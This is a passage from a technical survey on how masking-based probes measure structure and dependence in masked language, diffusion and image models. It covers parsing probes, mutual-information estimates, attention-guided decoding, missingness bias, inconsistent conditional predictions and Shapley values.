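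$$\alpha_A(i,j) = \sum_{m=i}^{j-1}\,\sum_{B,C} \alpha_B(i,m)\,\alpha_C(m+1,j)\,P(A \to BC)$$

The outside probability $\beta_A(i,j)$ is the chance that the grammar generates the rest of the sentence with an $A$ in place of the span from $i$ to $j$. Multiplying it by the inside probability, the chance that $A$ generates the words in that span, gives the probability that the grammar generates the whole sentence with $A$ covering the span. A parser can then add up these probabilities over the spans in each tree and choose the tree with the highest total.

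Zhao and colleagues prove that this algorithm achieves the lowest possible masked-word loss on text from the grammar. The loss is lowest when the model's prediction equals the true probability of the hidden word given the visible ones. For a single hidden word at position $i$, the outside probability depends only on the other words, so the algorithm already provides what is needed:

$$p(w_i = w \mid \text{visible words}) \;\propto\; \sum_{A} \beta_A(i,i)\,P(A \to w)$$

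The best guess for a masked word comes from working out which grammar symbols could fill the gap and how often each produces a given word. This is a reason to expect masked training to encourage parsing, but it doesn't prove that a trained model parses, since any other procedure that gives the same probabilities has the same loss.

A transformer also needs enough capacity to run the algorithm. The newspaper grammar has about 1,600 symbols, so an exact version would need about 1,600 attention heads (parallel attention units) in each layer, compared with 12 in BERT. Zhao and colleagues designed an approximate version with 15 heads that still parses newspaper sentences with an F1 of 71.3, against 78.8 for the full algorithm. However, it needs about two layers per word, or roughly 50 for a 25-word sentence, and they do not know how to reduce this to BERT's 12 layers.

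They then tested what their trained models had learned. The results below come from testing a model with 12 layers and 12 heads on new sentences from the grammar.

| Method | Sentence F1 |
|---|---|
| Inside-Outside algorithm with the true grammar | 81.6 |
| Small network trained on the model's best layer | 73.7 |
| Linear probe trained on the model's best layer | 71.3 |
| Small network trained on the input vectors of three neighbouring words | 62.7 |
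| Small network trained on the input vector of one word | 39.1 |

Even the exact algorithm doesn't reach 100, because several trees can generate the same sentence and the most probable tree is not always the one that generated it. The network given only three neighbouring words comes within 11 points of the best probe, although its input has not passed through any layer of the model. Zhao and colleagues warn that F1 weights all spans equally and most spans are short, so a method can score well while missing the long-range structure.

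A second set of probes predicted the span probabilities that the algorithm calculates for real newspaper sentences. The small network's predictions correlated with the true values at 0.93 for two-word spans and 0.77 for ten-word spans. The linear probe's correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.51 over the same range. The models' activations therefore contain information that closely matches the algorithm's intermediate results, at least for short spans.

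All of these results rely on trained probes. In Zhao and colleagues' random-label control, the linear probe on one layer was 80.1% accurate on real labels and 59.5% accurate on random ones. The activations therefore contribute to the probe's accuracy, but the control doesn't show that the model uses the information to predict words. A masking-based probe could test this more directly on the same data, because the grammar determines the true value of every conditional probability. Researchers could compare a model's CPMI for two words with the correct CPMI, without needing a reference tree.

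### Training on shuffled text

Researchers can also remove a known structure from the training data and check whether a probe still reports it. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained versions of RoBERTa on altered text from books and Wikipedia. For one version, they fully shuffled the words within each sentence. For another, they shuffled each sentence but kept chunks of up to four words together. For a third, they drew words at random according to their overall frequency, which removed information about which words occur together as well as about their order.

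After fine-tuning on ordinary text, the model trained on fully shuffled sentences scored on average only 3.3 points below the normally trained model on a set of language tasks. It was 4.8 points behind on PAWS, a paraphrase test whose sentence pairs share most of their words but differ in order. The shuffled model did this well partly because fine-tuning gave it a chance to learn word order. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning text as well, accuracy fell noticeably on most tasks.

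Not all of the probes detected the missing structure. The table compares a trained parsing probe with two tests that hide a word and check whether the model gives the grammatical form a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

| Score (%) | Normal text | Four-word chunks shuffled | All words shuffled | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase test (PAWS), after fine-tuning | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.7 | 58.6 |
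| Trained parsing probe (UAS) | 80.4 | 78.0 | 69.3 | 74.2 |
| Hidden verb in Wikipedia sentences | 91.2 | 66.9 | 59.0 | 65.4 |
| Hidden word in constructed sentences | 88.1 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 50.1 |

The trained probe scores almost as high on the model that saw shuffled four-word chunks as on the normal one. It reaches 74.2% even on the model trained on random words, whose training text contained no grammar, so the probe must have learned most of what it needed from its 12,543 labelled sentences. Other trained probes were no more reliable. One that predicts the depth of the parse tree scored 40.2% on the fully shuffled model and 36.0% on the normal one.

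The two masked-word tests separate the normal model from all the others by at least 14 points. On a third such test, which uses random substitute words, the normal model scored 68.7% and the fully shuffled one 68.1%, with large differences between training runs. Masked-word tests can therefore also miss a real difference, but two of the three showed one that the parsing probe barely detected.

These tests score one restored word and don't measure how words affect each other. A model trained on sentences with fully shuffled words could still produce a strong link between "pilot" and "flew" in an impact matrix, because the two words appear in the same sentences whatever their order. Running perturbed masking or CPMI on such a model would show how much of the methods' agreement with grammar comes from co-occurrence alone.

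### Dependence that a single prediction cannot show

The simplest data with known structure has two tokens per example. Zhang, Schwing and Zhao (2025), in *Variational Masked Diffusion Models*, trained a masked diffusion model on ten pairs of digits in which the second digit is always one more than the first (and 0 follows 9). When the model filled one blank and then the other, 99.97% of its pairs were valid. When it filled both at once, 10.18% were valid, about what random guessing would give.

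The model had learned the rule in both cases. With both blanks hidden, each digit is equally likely at each position, so the model's two predictions are correct. But because the predictions are separate, they don't show that a 3 requires a 4. As *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) notes, filling several blanks from separate predictions amounts to assuming that the blanks are independent given the visible text.

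Mutual information, which measures how much one token reveals about another, is exactly $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats for these pairs (nats are units of information based on the natural logarithm). Zhang and colleagues found that the divergence between the generated pairs and the true distribution was also 2.3, so filling both blanks at once loses all of the dependence. They reduced the divergence to 0.08 by adding a shared random variable that influences both predictions, which raised the share of valid pairs to 93.2%.

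To find out with a probe whether two hidden tokens depend on each other, a researcher has to change one and run the model again.

### Mutual information in Sudoku and proteins

The pairwise method that Wang and colleagues use for parallel decoding does this systematically, by trying every value in every hidden position. For hidden positions $i$ and $j$ and visible context $C$, they calculate

$$I(X_i; X_j \mid C) = H(X_j \mid C) - H(X_j \mid X_i, C)$$

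where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty of a prediction. The second term is the average uncertainty at $j$ over the possible values at $i$, weighted by their probability. As with CPMI, a trained model can give different results for the two directions.

Training the small network that estimates the whole matrix involves hiding a random share of each example, calculating the exact values, and reducing the squared difference between those values and the network's output. The Sudoku network has about 100,000 parameters and takes its input from a model with 4.2 million. The protein experiment used ESM-C, a published protein model with 300 million parameters, and trained the network on 10,000 proteins. The network saves a lot of computation, since the exact calculation for a protein with 100 positions and 20 possible amino acids at each takes 2,001 runs.

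Wang and colleagues say that the resulting maps recover known constraints, although they call their estimator "far from perfect". The direct evidence is thin: one Sudoku board, where the two cells that could hold the bottom row's 1 have a mutual information of 0.44 nats. They do not report how many of the strongest links join cells that share a row, column or box. For proteins, they measured how far generated sequences diverged from real ones. The divergence was 0.136 when the estimates guided decoding and 0.185 when the model filled four positions at a time regardless of dependence, even though the guided method used fewer runs (15.3 against 19.1). Filling one position at a time gave a lower divergence, 0.093, but took 74.8 runs. These results show that the estimates are useful for decoding, but not that they match contacts in a folded protein.

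The Sudoku rules are also an imperfect standard for mutual information. If a puzzle has only one solution, a perfect solver is certain of every cell, so the mutual information between any two cells is zero, even if they are in the same row. Links appear only where the model is still uncertain, so a missing link may mean that the model has already solved the two cells rather than that it has failed to learn the rule.

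### Attention as a cheaper substitute

Attention weights are available from a single run, so several decoding methods use them in place of a dependence measure. The best evidence for this comes from Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, who tested it on sequences of nine tokens. The first five, $X_1$ to $X_5$, are random values of 0, 1 or 2, and the other four follow from them:

$$Y_i = (X_i + X_{i+1}) \bmod 3$$

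Each rule involves three tokens, so 12 of the 36 token pairs are linked. Kim and colleagues trained a small masked diffusion model on this data and scored each pair by its average attention in both directions in the top two layers. A randomly chosen linked pair scored higher than a randomly chosen unlinked pair about 93% of the time, and average attention was 2.2 times as high for linked pairs. Distance cannot explain the result, because $Y_i$ comes four and five places after the tokens that determine it.

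The same example shows that high attention between two tokens does not measure their current dependence. On a blank sequence, the mutual information is zero for all 36 pairs. Revealing $X_1$, for example, gives no information about $Y_1$, because $X_2$ could still have any value. Once $X_2$ is visible, $X_1$ determines $Y_1$. The dependence can disappear again later, since a hidden $X_2$ also follows from $X_3$ and $Y_2$. Averaged over all these stages, attention identified the linked pairs, so it probably reflects which tokens share a rule more than how much revealing one would currently change the prediction for the other. That may still be useful to a decoder.

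Evidence from larger models is less direct. *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion), attention is higher between two hidden numbers in the same sum or product than between two in different ones. Numbers in the same expression are also usually closer together, so a test like this has to rule out distance as the cause.

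Distance mattered a great deal in a related method. In *DOS*, Zhou, Hu and Huang (2026) rank each hidden position by the total attention from it to the visible tokens, then fill the highest-ranked position. The aim is to fill in a token only after the tokens it depends on are in place. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they report that LLaDA solved 84.3% with this method and at most 33.8% with methods that choose positions by confidence.

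In *Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Berrayana, Malon and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison and added a baseline that fills positions from left to right. With first-layer attention, DOS filled positions almost exactly left to right on every task. On LLaDA, its scores were identical to the baseline's on all seven benchmarks, including 76.95% on GSM8K. These models' position encoding tends to weaken attention with distance, so the blank nearest the visible text usually ranks highest.

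Part of the original advantage also came from a flaw in the comparison. Confidence-based methods tend to fill the end of the answer with end-of-text tokens too early, which leaves little room for reasoning. When Berrayana and colleagues prevented this, the GSM8K score of the method that prefers the largest gap between the top two candidates rose from 50.3% to 64.4%. Filling in tokens from left to right still did better on GSM8K, but not on Sudoku, where the order of the cells on the page has little to do with their constraints. On 9-by-9 puzzles, LLaDA filled 21.7% of cells correctly with DOS and 39.3% with the largest-gap method.

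Attention from later layers did not solve the problem. LLaDA still stayed close to left-to-right order. Dream departed from it more often, but its accuracy did not improve significantly on any task. These results concern the total attention from a blank to the visible text, so they don't contradict Kim and colleagues' findings about pairs of blanks. But they show that researchers cannot assume attention reflects dependence without comparing it with distance.

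### Revealing the true value

Berrayana and colleagues also propose measuring dependence without using attention, by revealing one hidden position and measuring how much the prediction at another changes. They first checked on 4-by-4 Sudoku that this kind of test reflects the rules. Each cell has seven peers, the cells that share its row, column or box. Starting from a partly solved puzzle, they revealed the true values of seven cells and recorded the model's error on a target cell.

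| Cells revealed | Error, LLaDA | Error, Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Seven peers | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Seven non-peers | 60.2% | 19.6% |

Revealing random cells gave errors between these values. The target's row alone contains the other three digits, so the peers determine the answer, and both models used them. Each case reveals the same number of cells, so the difference in error must come from which cells are revealed.

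For a target position $v$ and another hidden position $u$ with true value $x_u^*$, the effect of revealing $u$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another:

$$\Delta(v \leftarrow u) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(X_v \mid X_u = x_u^*, R)\;\|\;p(X_v \mid R)\big)$$

Here $R$ is everything already visible. The Pre-Commit score $\mu(v)$ is the largest such effect over all hidden positions $u$. A high score means some missing token would substantially change the prediction, so it is too early to fill in $v$.

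Suppose a model gives a cell probabilities of 0.5 for the digit 3, 0.4 for 1 and 0.1 for 4. Revealing a 3 elsewhere in the row rules out 3 for this cell, and the probabilities become 0, 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is $0.8\ln 2 + 0.2\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and the model's top choice changes from 3 to 1.

The Pre-Commit score uses only the true value of $u$, whereas mutual information averages over all possible values, weighted by the model's probabilities. Berrayana and colleagues chose the true value because, if the model were confidently wrong about $u$, an average would depend mostly on the wrong value. The score can be used to evaluate a decoder but not to guide one, because computing it requires the correct answers.

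They prove that a prediction is safe from any single reveal if its margin $m(v)$, the gap between the probabilities of its top two candidates, is large enough:

$$m(v) > \sqrt{2\mu(v)}$$

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, by which a divergence of at most $\mu$ can change the probability of any outcome by at most $\sqrt{\mu/2}$. In the worst case, the top candidate loses that much and a rival gains it, which closes a gap of $2\sqrt{\mu/2} = \sqrt{2\mu}$. The guarantee therefore requires a margin above $\sqrt{2\mu}$, and since a margin cannot exceed 1, it never applies when $\mu$ is 0.5 or more. In Sudoku tests with LLaDA, the top choice never changed in the 4,244 reveals that met this condition, as the proof requires. When the margin was far below the threshold, up to 46.5% of reveals on 9-by-9 boards changed the top choice.

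Berrayana and colleagues then had Dream solve 100 puzzles on 9-by-9 grids and sorted each filled cell into one of three groups. "Guaranteed" cells met the condition. "Stable" cells did not meet it, but no single reveal changed the model's choice. "Unstable" cells were those where at least one reveal changed the model's choice.

| Decoding method | Guaranteed (correct) | Stable (correct) | Unstable (correct) |
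|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin first | 62.9% (76.8%) | 13.3% (56.9%) | 23.9% (7.5%) |
| Lowest entropy first | 59.7% (77.3%) | 11.6% (61.2%) | 28.7% (12.2%) |
| Left to right, or DOS | 47.4% (73.1%) | 12.1% (70.4%) | 40.5% (20.7%) |

Unstable choices were rarely correct and accounted for more than half of each method's errors. Attention-based decoding made the most unstable choices, although it was designed to avoid them. Choosing cells by confidence already avoids many premature choices, so a better measure of dependence could help mainly where the margin is small.

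About a quarter of the guaranteed choices were still wrong. Correcting some of them may have required revealing two or more tokens, which a score based on revealing one token cannot detect. The nine-token example is an extreme case of this. On a blank sequence, a perfectly trained model's Pre-Commit score is zero for every token, even though every token belongs to a rule. Berrayana and colleagues extend their definition and proof to sets of $k$ revealed tokens, but the number of sets to check grows quickly with $k$.

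### How many runs it takes to find the structure

The compute required is a problem for every method that reruns the model. *Counterfactual Probing for Parallel Unmasking with Hidden Forest Structure* (2026) examines how far shared tests can reduce this compute when the dependencies form a forest, a set of trees without loops. In a forest, when every other token is fixed, a token's probabilities depend only on its direct neighbours.

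To test whether $i$ and $j$ are neighbours, the method hides $j$, fills all other positions with provisional values, and compares the predictions at $j$ for different values at $i$. If the predictions differ by more than the model's possible error, $i$ and $j$ are linked. With 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 1,000, testing every value for every ordered pair separately would take 999 million runs.

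The method reduces this number in three ways:

- It tests only the more frequent values at each position, plus one representative of the rare ones.
- It assigns positions to random groups, changes all positions in one group at the same time, and reads the predictions for many hidden positions from the same run.
- It repeats the test with new random groups and takes a majority vote, because another neighbour of $j$ may change at the same time as $i$ and spoil a single test.

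The sampler then fills tokens with many apparent neighbours one at a time. Once the remaining trees have few links per token, it can repeatedly fill one central token in each tree in parallel, splitting the trees into smaller ones. For a sequence of length $N$ and a fixed accuracy, the total number of runs, including the tests, grows no faster than about $N^{2/3 + 1/(9s)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $s > 1$ describes how quickly word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones. The exponent is always below $7/9$, so for long enough sequences the method needs fewer runs than filling one token at a time.

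The paper also proves that for any sampler of this type to be accurate on every such forest, either the number of tests or the number of rounds of filling must grow as a power of $N$. Sharing tests reduces the work of finding unknown dependencies but cannot eliminate it.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Every link must have a detectable effect whatever the other tokens are, rare values must be nearly interchangeable, and the dependencies must form a forest. The forest assumption excludes Sudoku, where the nine cells of a row all constrain one another. The experiments, on sequences of 8,192 to 16,384 tokens, used exact probabilities instead of a trained model's predictions.

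The accuracy requirement is the hardest to meet in practice. The model's predictions must be close to the true probabilities for every partly filled sequence the method might use, including sequences whose provisional values make no sense together. Training on ordinary text makes a model accurate on average over inputs like those it was trained on, but doesn't ensure accuracy on the unusual inputs a probe creates.

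## How the mask itself distorts the measurement

A masking-based probe attributes the change in a model's prediction to the information that the mask removed. This attribution can be wrong even for a model that has learned its task well. The masked input may be unlike anything in the training data, the model's predictions under different masks may contradict each other, or the same evidence may appear in more than one place.

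### Unnatural input in image models

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) measured how image classifiers respond to missing patches. It compared two networks of similar size trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels, so a patch can only be removed by painting over it. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which turns each 16-by-16-pixel patch into a token and can process any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues blackened patches for ResNet-50 and deleted the corresponding tokens for ViT-S.

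ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were blacked out. A grid of black squares resembles a crossword. When half the patches were removed at random from each of a large set of photographs, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes of this kind, including "maze" and "carton". ViT-S still predicted the different classes about equally often.

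Losing the important parts of the picture does not explain these mistakes. ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues began by blacking out the least salient patches, which are mostly background. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones.

This effect can easily lead to a false finding. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the networks still identified the same other objects. ResNet-50's list of objects changed more than ViT-S's. A researcher who had tested only ResNet-50 might have concluded that it relies heavily on people to recognise the things around them.

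Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, a random colour or random noise gave much the same results as filling them with black. Blurring them reduced the bias, but a blurred patch still contains information. Jain and colleagues could roughly recognise the subject of a fully blurred photograph.

### What the bias does to explanations

LIME, a popular method for explaining single predictions, masks random sets of patches (1,000 sets per image in these experiments) and records the classifier's score for its original answer each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts this score based on which patches are visible, and uses each patch's weight in that model as the patch's importance.

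Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different mask colours. If the method measured only the loss of information, the colour should hardly matter. But for ResNet-50, the patches LIME ranked highest under one colour matched those under another little better than random. The explanations for ViT-S were identical across colours only because its masked patches were deleted instead of coloured in, so their agreement isn't evidence that they were right.

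A better test removes the patches that an explanation ranks highest and counts how many predictions change. On ViT-S, removing the patches ranked highest by the model's own explanations changed the most predictions, followed by those ranked highest by the explanations of a second ViT-S trained from a different random start. Using ResNet-50's explanations or random rankings changed few. On ResNet-50, predictions changed at about the same rate with all the explanations, including the random ones. LIME's explanations of ResNet-50 may still have had some value, because the test also blackens patches, and the damage from the masks may have hidden any difference between good and bad rankings.

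### Deleting tokens and training with masks

Deleting tokens works well for a vision transformer because the model adds a position to each patch before the researcher removes any. The remaining tokens keep their positions, and attention operates over fewer tokens. ViT-S tolerated deleted tokens even though the only image augmentations in its training were cropping and flipping.

Part of the advantage comes from the transformer rather than the deletion. With blackened patches, ViT-S still did much better than ResNet-50, though not as well as with deleted tokens. Deletion also removes only whole tokens, so cutting out an irregular region removes some of its surroundings too, and methods that fade a patch gradually can't use deletion.

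Another remedy is to train on masked input. Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half of each image's patches missing. This largely corrected ResNet-50, and LIME's explanations of the retrained network were clearly better than random ones. ViT-S behaved about the same as before. Retraining takes extra computation, and again the findings may not hold for the original model.

A model that used masks in its ordinary training avoids this drawback if the probe's masks resemble the ones in training. A sentence with 90% of its words hidden is still unfamiliar to BERT, but not to a masked diffusion language model.

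### Correcting the output afterwards

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) proposes a correction for missingness bias that leaves the model unchanged. In one example, a classifier detects a tumour in a full brain scan but labels the scan "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of the image and leave the tumour visible.

They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier chooses each class. If $p$ gives the shares of the classes on full inputs and $q$ the shares on randomly masked ones, the bias is the divergence

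$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

For example, if a classifier labels 50% of the full scans "healthy" but 90% of the masked scans, the bias is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$.

Their method, MCal, adjusts the raw scores, called logits, that a classifier computes for its $m$ classes. It replaces the vector of scores $z$ with

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

and chooses $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output for a masked input matches the classifier's own answer for the full input. With four classes, this means fitting only 20 numbers. The fitting problem is convex, so standard training finds the best correction of this form, and in their experiments it took at most five seconds. Because the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is missing, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking rate.

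They tested MCal on eight medical datasets, using a vision transformer for images, Llama 3.1 8B for exam questions and a decision-tree model for tables of measurements. The table shows the bias on four of these datasets. "Built-in handling" means blocking attention to the missing parts in the vision transformer and Llama, and using the decision-tree model's own option for missing values.

| Dataset | Unmodified | Retrained with masks | Built-in handling | MCal |
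|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Exam questions (MedQA) | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| Breast cancer measurements | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |

MCal had the lowest bias on every dataset except the brain scans, where retraining did better. Retraining did not reduce Llama's bias on MedQA, so training with masks does not reliably reduce bias even when the masks match those in the test. Masking with average-coloured patches instead of black ones lowered the bias on chest X-rays to 0.097 but raised it on brain scans to 0.151.

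Jain and colleagues found that removing tokens eliminated the skew on ImageNet, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for built-in handling in the medical vision transformer. There, blocking attention to the missing patches barely helped on X-rays and made the bias worse on brain scans. The different classes may explain some of the discrepancy. ImageNet has no class for an empty picture, whereas "healthy" means a scan without a visible tumour, so it is a reasonable answer when the mask covers the tumour.

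The bias score cannot distinguish such answers from real distortion. If 60% of scans are healthy and a mask hides everything, the best guess is always "healthy", and the score would be $\ln(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$ even though the mask has not misled the model. The score can also be too low, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Lost information does not fully explain the skew, however, because Sridhar and colleagues still found it when they did not mask the central patches, where tumours are most likely.

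MCal's advantage over retraining depends on having a separate correction for each masking rate. A single correction for all rates typically did worse than retraining. MCal also adjusts only the final scores. If black patches stop a network from detecting a tumour, and its scores become the same as for a healthy brain, no adjustment of those scores can separate the two cases. Sridhar and colleagues call the bias superficial because such a simple correction removed most of it, but they say this may not hold for all models.

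The evidence that MCal improves explanations is weaker than the evidence that it reduces the bias. On brain scans, Sridhar and colleagues kept only the patches ranked highest by LIME or a related method, SHAP, and found that the model lost less confidence after calibration. But MCal trains predictions on masked inputs to be closer to the prediction on the full input, so some of this gain would appear even if the explanations were no better.

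For a language model's own word predictions, the full correction would need about 900 million numbers with BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting when there are many classes, and suggest adjusting each score separately, which would take 60,000 numbers for BERT.

### Predictions that fit no joint distribution

A masked language model can make a sensible prediction under every mask and still contradict itself. Suppose a sentence begins with "Brown" or "White", followed by "cats" or "dogs", and no other words are possible. A researcher hides one of the two words at a time and gets these predictions, which are invented:

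| Visible word | Prediction for the hidden word |
|---|---|
| Brown | cats 0.8, dogs 0.2 |
| White | cats 0.5, dogs 0.5 |
| cats | Brown 0.5, White 0.5 |
| dogs | Brown 0.5, White 0.5 |

These predictions imply two different ratios between the probabilities of "Brown cats" and "White dogs". The first row makes "Brown cats" four times as likely as "Brown dogs", and the last makes "Brown dogs" as likely as "White dogs", so "Brown cats" must be four times as likely as "White dogs". But the third row makes "Brown cats" as likely as "White cats", and the second makes "White cats" as likely as "White dogs", so "Brown cats" and "White dogs" must be equally likely. No set of probabilities for the four phrases (a joint distribution) can therefore satisfy all four rows.

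For two possible first words, $x_1$ and $x_1'$, and two possible second words, $x_2$ and $x_2'$, consistent predictions have to satisfy

$$\frac{p(x_2 \mid x_1)}{p(x_2' \mid x_1)} \cdot \frac{p(x_1 \mid x_2')}{p(x_1' \mid x_2')} = \frac{p(x_1 \mid x_2)}{p(x_1' \mid x_2)} \cdot \frac{p(x_2 \mid x_1')}{p(x_2' \mid x_1')}$$

because both sides equal $p(x_1, x_2)/p(x_1', x_2')$. In the example, the left side is 4 and the right side is 1.

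This matters for any probe that measures dependence. In the example, the colour affects the prediction for the animal, but the animal does not affect the prediction for the colour. Dependence within a single distribution is mutual, so an impact matrix with such a pair of entries cannot describe a single distribution over sentences.

Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, trace the problem to the number of predictions a masked model can make. Three numbers determine the probabilities of four phrases, since the probabilities add up to 1. The model supplies four, one for each row of the table, and nothing in its design makes the fourth agree with the other three. For a sequence of $L$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|V|$, the joint distribution has $|V|^L - 1$ free numbers, while the predictions for single hidden tokens have

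$$L\,(|V|^L - |V|^{L-1})$$

A left-to-right model gives exactly as many numbers as it takes to specify the joint distribution. In the example, it gives one probability for the first word and one for the second word after each possible first word. Its predictions are therefore always consistent with each other, even before training.

Young and colleagues found contradictions in models ranging in size from RoBERTa-base to UL2-20B. Their abstract names BERT-base as the smallest, but their experiments used RoBERTa-base, which has the same architecture. They collected 7,431 sets of four two-word phrases like those above, each in a real context. For each set, they calculated one of the eight probabilities in the equation from the other seven and compared it with the model's own prediction. The two differed by a factor of about 2.3 in RoBERTa-base and 2.2 in RoBERTa-large, and some of the calculated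 probabilities were greater than 1. Young and colleagues generated the alternative phrases automatically and caution that another selection could give somewhat different figures.

The larger models, T5-11B and UL2-20B, can fill a single blank with several words, so Young and colleagues could change the mask without changing the information. For example, a model can receive either "The cutest cat breed in the world is the ___" or "The cutest cat breed in the ___" along with the start of the missing text, "world is the". The next word should have the same probabilities in both cases. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, two such versions led UL2-20B to different answers 14% of the time on average, excluding subjects on which its usual accuracy was 40% or lower.

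Young and colleagues' remedy, Ensemble of Conditionals, runs up to ten versions of the mask and picks the answer that receives the highest probability in any of them. This often improved accuracy, and more versions tended to help more. They regard it as a patch and think the real solution has to come from training. The method is less useful for a probe, because the highest probabilities from several masks need not add up to 1, so a researcher cannot treat them as a distribution.

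### Testing whether the order of filling matters

Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *ConTestS*, tested consistency by filling in two neighbouring words in both orders. They hid both words, took the model's probability for the first, revealed it, and took the probability for the second. The product is the probability of the pair. They then started with the second word instead. The discrepancy between the two orders is

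$$d = \log\big[p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)\big] - \log\big[p(x_2)\,p(x_1 \mid x_2)\big]$$

where every probability also depends on the rest of the sentence. Rearranging the terms shows that $d$ is the difference between the two CPMI values for the pair, which Hoover and colleagues' combined score conceals. A probe can report $d$ at no extra cost, since it uses the same model runs.

Wagner and colleagues tested seven masked language models and 11 models that generate text from left to right, using Wikipedia text and news articles published after the models' training. In a statistical test, the discrepancies were centred away from zero in all 18 models on Wikipedia and in 16 on news, meaning that one order tended to give higher probabilities than the other.

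This test can miss contradictions because a model passes if its discrepancies are large but fall equally on both sides of zero. The masked models had median discrepancies close to zero but a wide spread, so the two orders could disagree a good deal about a particular pair despite little overall bias. The spread matters more than the median for a probe that interprets single pairs of words.

The left-to-right models had medians further from zero. This is compatible with the proof that such models are consistent, because the proof applies to text they process in order. Wagner and colleagues gave them a prompt asking for the missing word, and each prompt is a new text. Some of the models may also have had trouble following the instruction, since the chat versions of Llama 2 ranked the correct words much lower than the other models did. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how model size affects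 consistency. Its abstract reports that larger masked models are more consistent and larger left-to-right models less so, but its discussion reports a significant trend only in the Flan-T5 family, where the spread shrinks with size.

### Duplicated evidence and evidence that works only in combination

Hiding one input at a time can mislead even when the model is perfectly trained, consistent and familiar with masks. Two small examples show why. In both, the target $T$ is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the model predicts it from two other bits, $A$ and $B$.

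In the copy example, $A$ and $B$ are both copies of $T$. In the XOR example, $A$ and $B$ are independent random bits, and $T$ is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. When the visible bits determine $T$, the model gives the right answer a probability of 1, so its loss is zero. Otherwise it can only give each answer a probability of 0.5, so its loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats.

| Hidden | Loss, copy | Loss, XOR |
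|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| $A$ only | 0 | 0.69 |
| $B$ only | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In each example, $A$ and $B$ together provide 0.69 nats of information about $T$. A probe that hides one bit at a time measures effects that add up to 0 in the copy example, missing all of this information, and 1.39 in the XOR example, counting it twice.

Ordinary sentences contain both patterns to some degree. In "These dogs are barking", both "These" and "dogs" show that the verb should be plural. If a researcher masks only "dogs", the model can still give "are" a higher probability than "is" because of "These". Each word would then have a small effect in an impact matrix, even though the model depends on the information they share. Data in which two tokens jointly determine a third, such as the sums in Kim and colleagues' nine-token sequences, behave like XOR.

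Starting with everything hidden and revealing one bit reverses the errors. In the copy example, revealing either bit reduces the loss by 0.69, so the gains add up to 1.39. In the XOR example, revealing either bit leaves the loss unchanged.

The copy result also assumes that the model uses whichever copy is available. If it had learned to use only $A$, hiding $A$ would raise the loss by 0.69 and hiding $B$ would not change it. The measurement would then correctly describe the model but reveal little about the data, in which the two bits are equally informative.

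### What Shapley values can and cannot separate

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, avoids double counting by averaging over all the orders in which inputs could be revealed. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ inputs and $v(S)$ the reduction in loss when only the inputs in $S$ are visible, compared with hiding everything. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

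The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. The values of all the inputs add up to the total reduction in loss, $v(N)$.

With two inputs there are two orders. In the copy example, $A$ contributes 0.69 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, because $B$ already determines the answer. In the XOR example, $A$ contributes nothing when it comes first and 0.69 when it comes second. The average is $0.69/2 \approx 0.35$ in both examples, and by symmetry $B$ has the same value. The values correctly add up to 0.69, but they don't distinguish a pair of copies from a pair of bits that are useless apart. LIME has the same limitation. If its masks cover the four combinations equally often and its score is the log probability of the right answer, its linear model gives each bit a weight of 0.35 in both examples.

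Hiding pairs as well as single inputs separates the two cases. Let $c(A)$ be the loss from hiding $A$, and $c(A,B)$ the loss from hiding both. The useful quantity is

$$c(A,B) - c(A) - c(B)$$

This is $+0.69$ for the copies and $-0.69$ for XOR. A value of zero means that the separate effects of masking $A$ and $B$ add up, as they would if each determined a different part of the answer.

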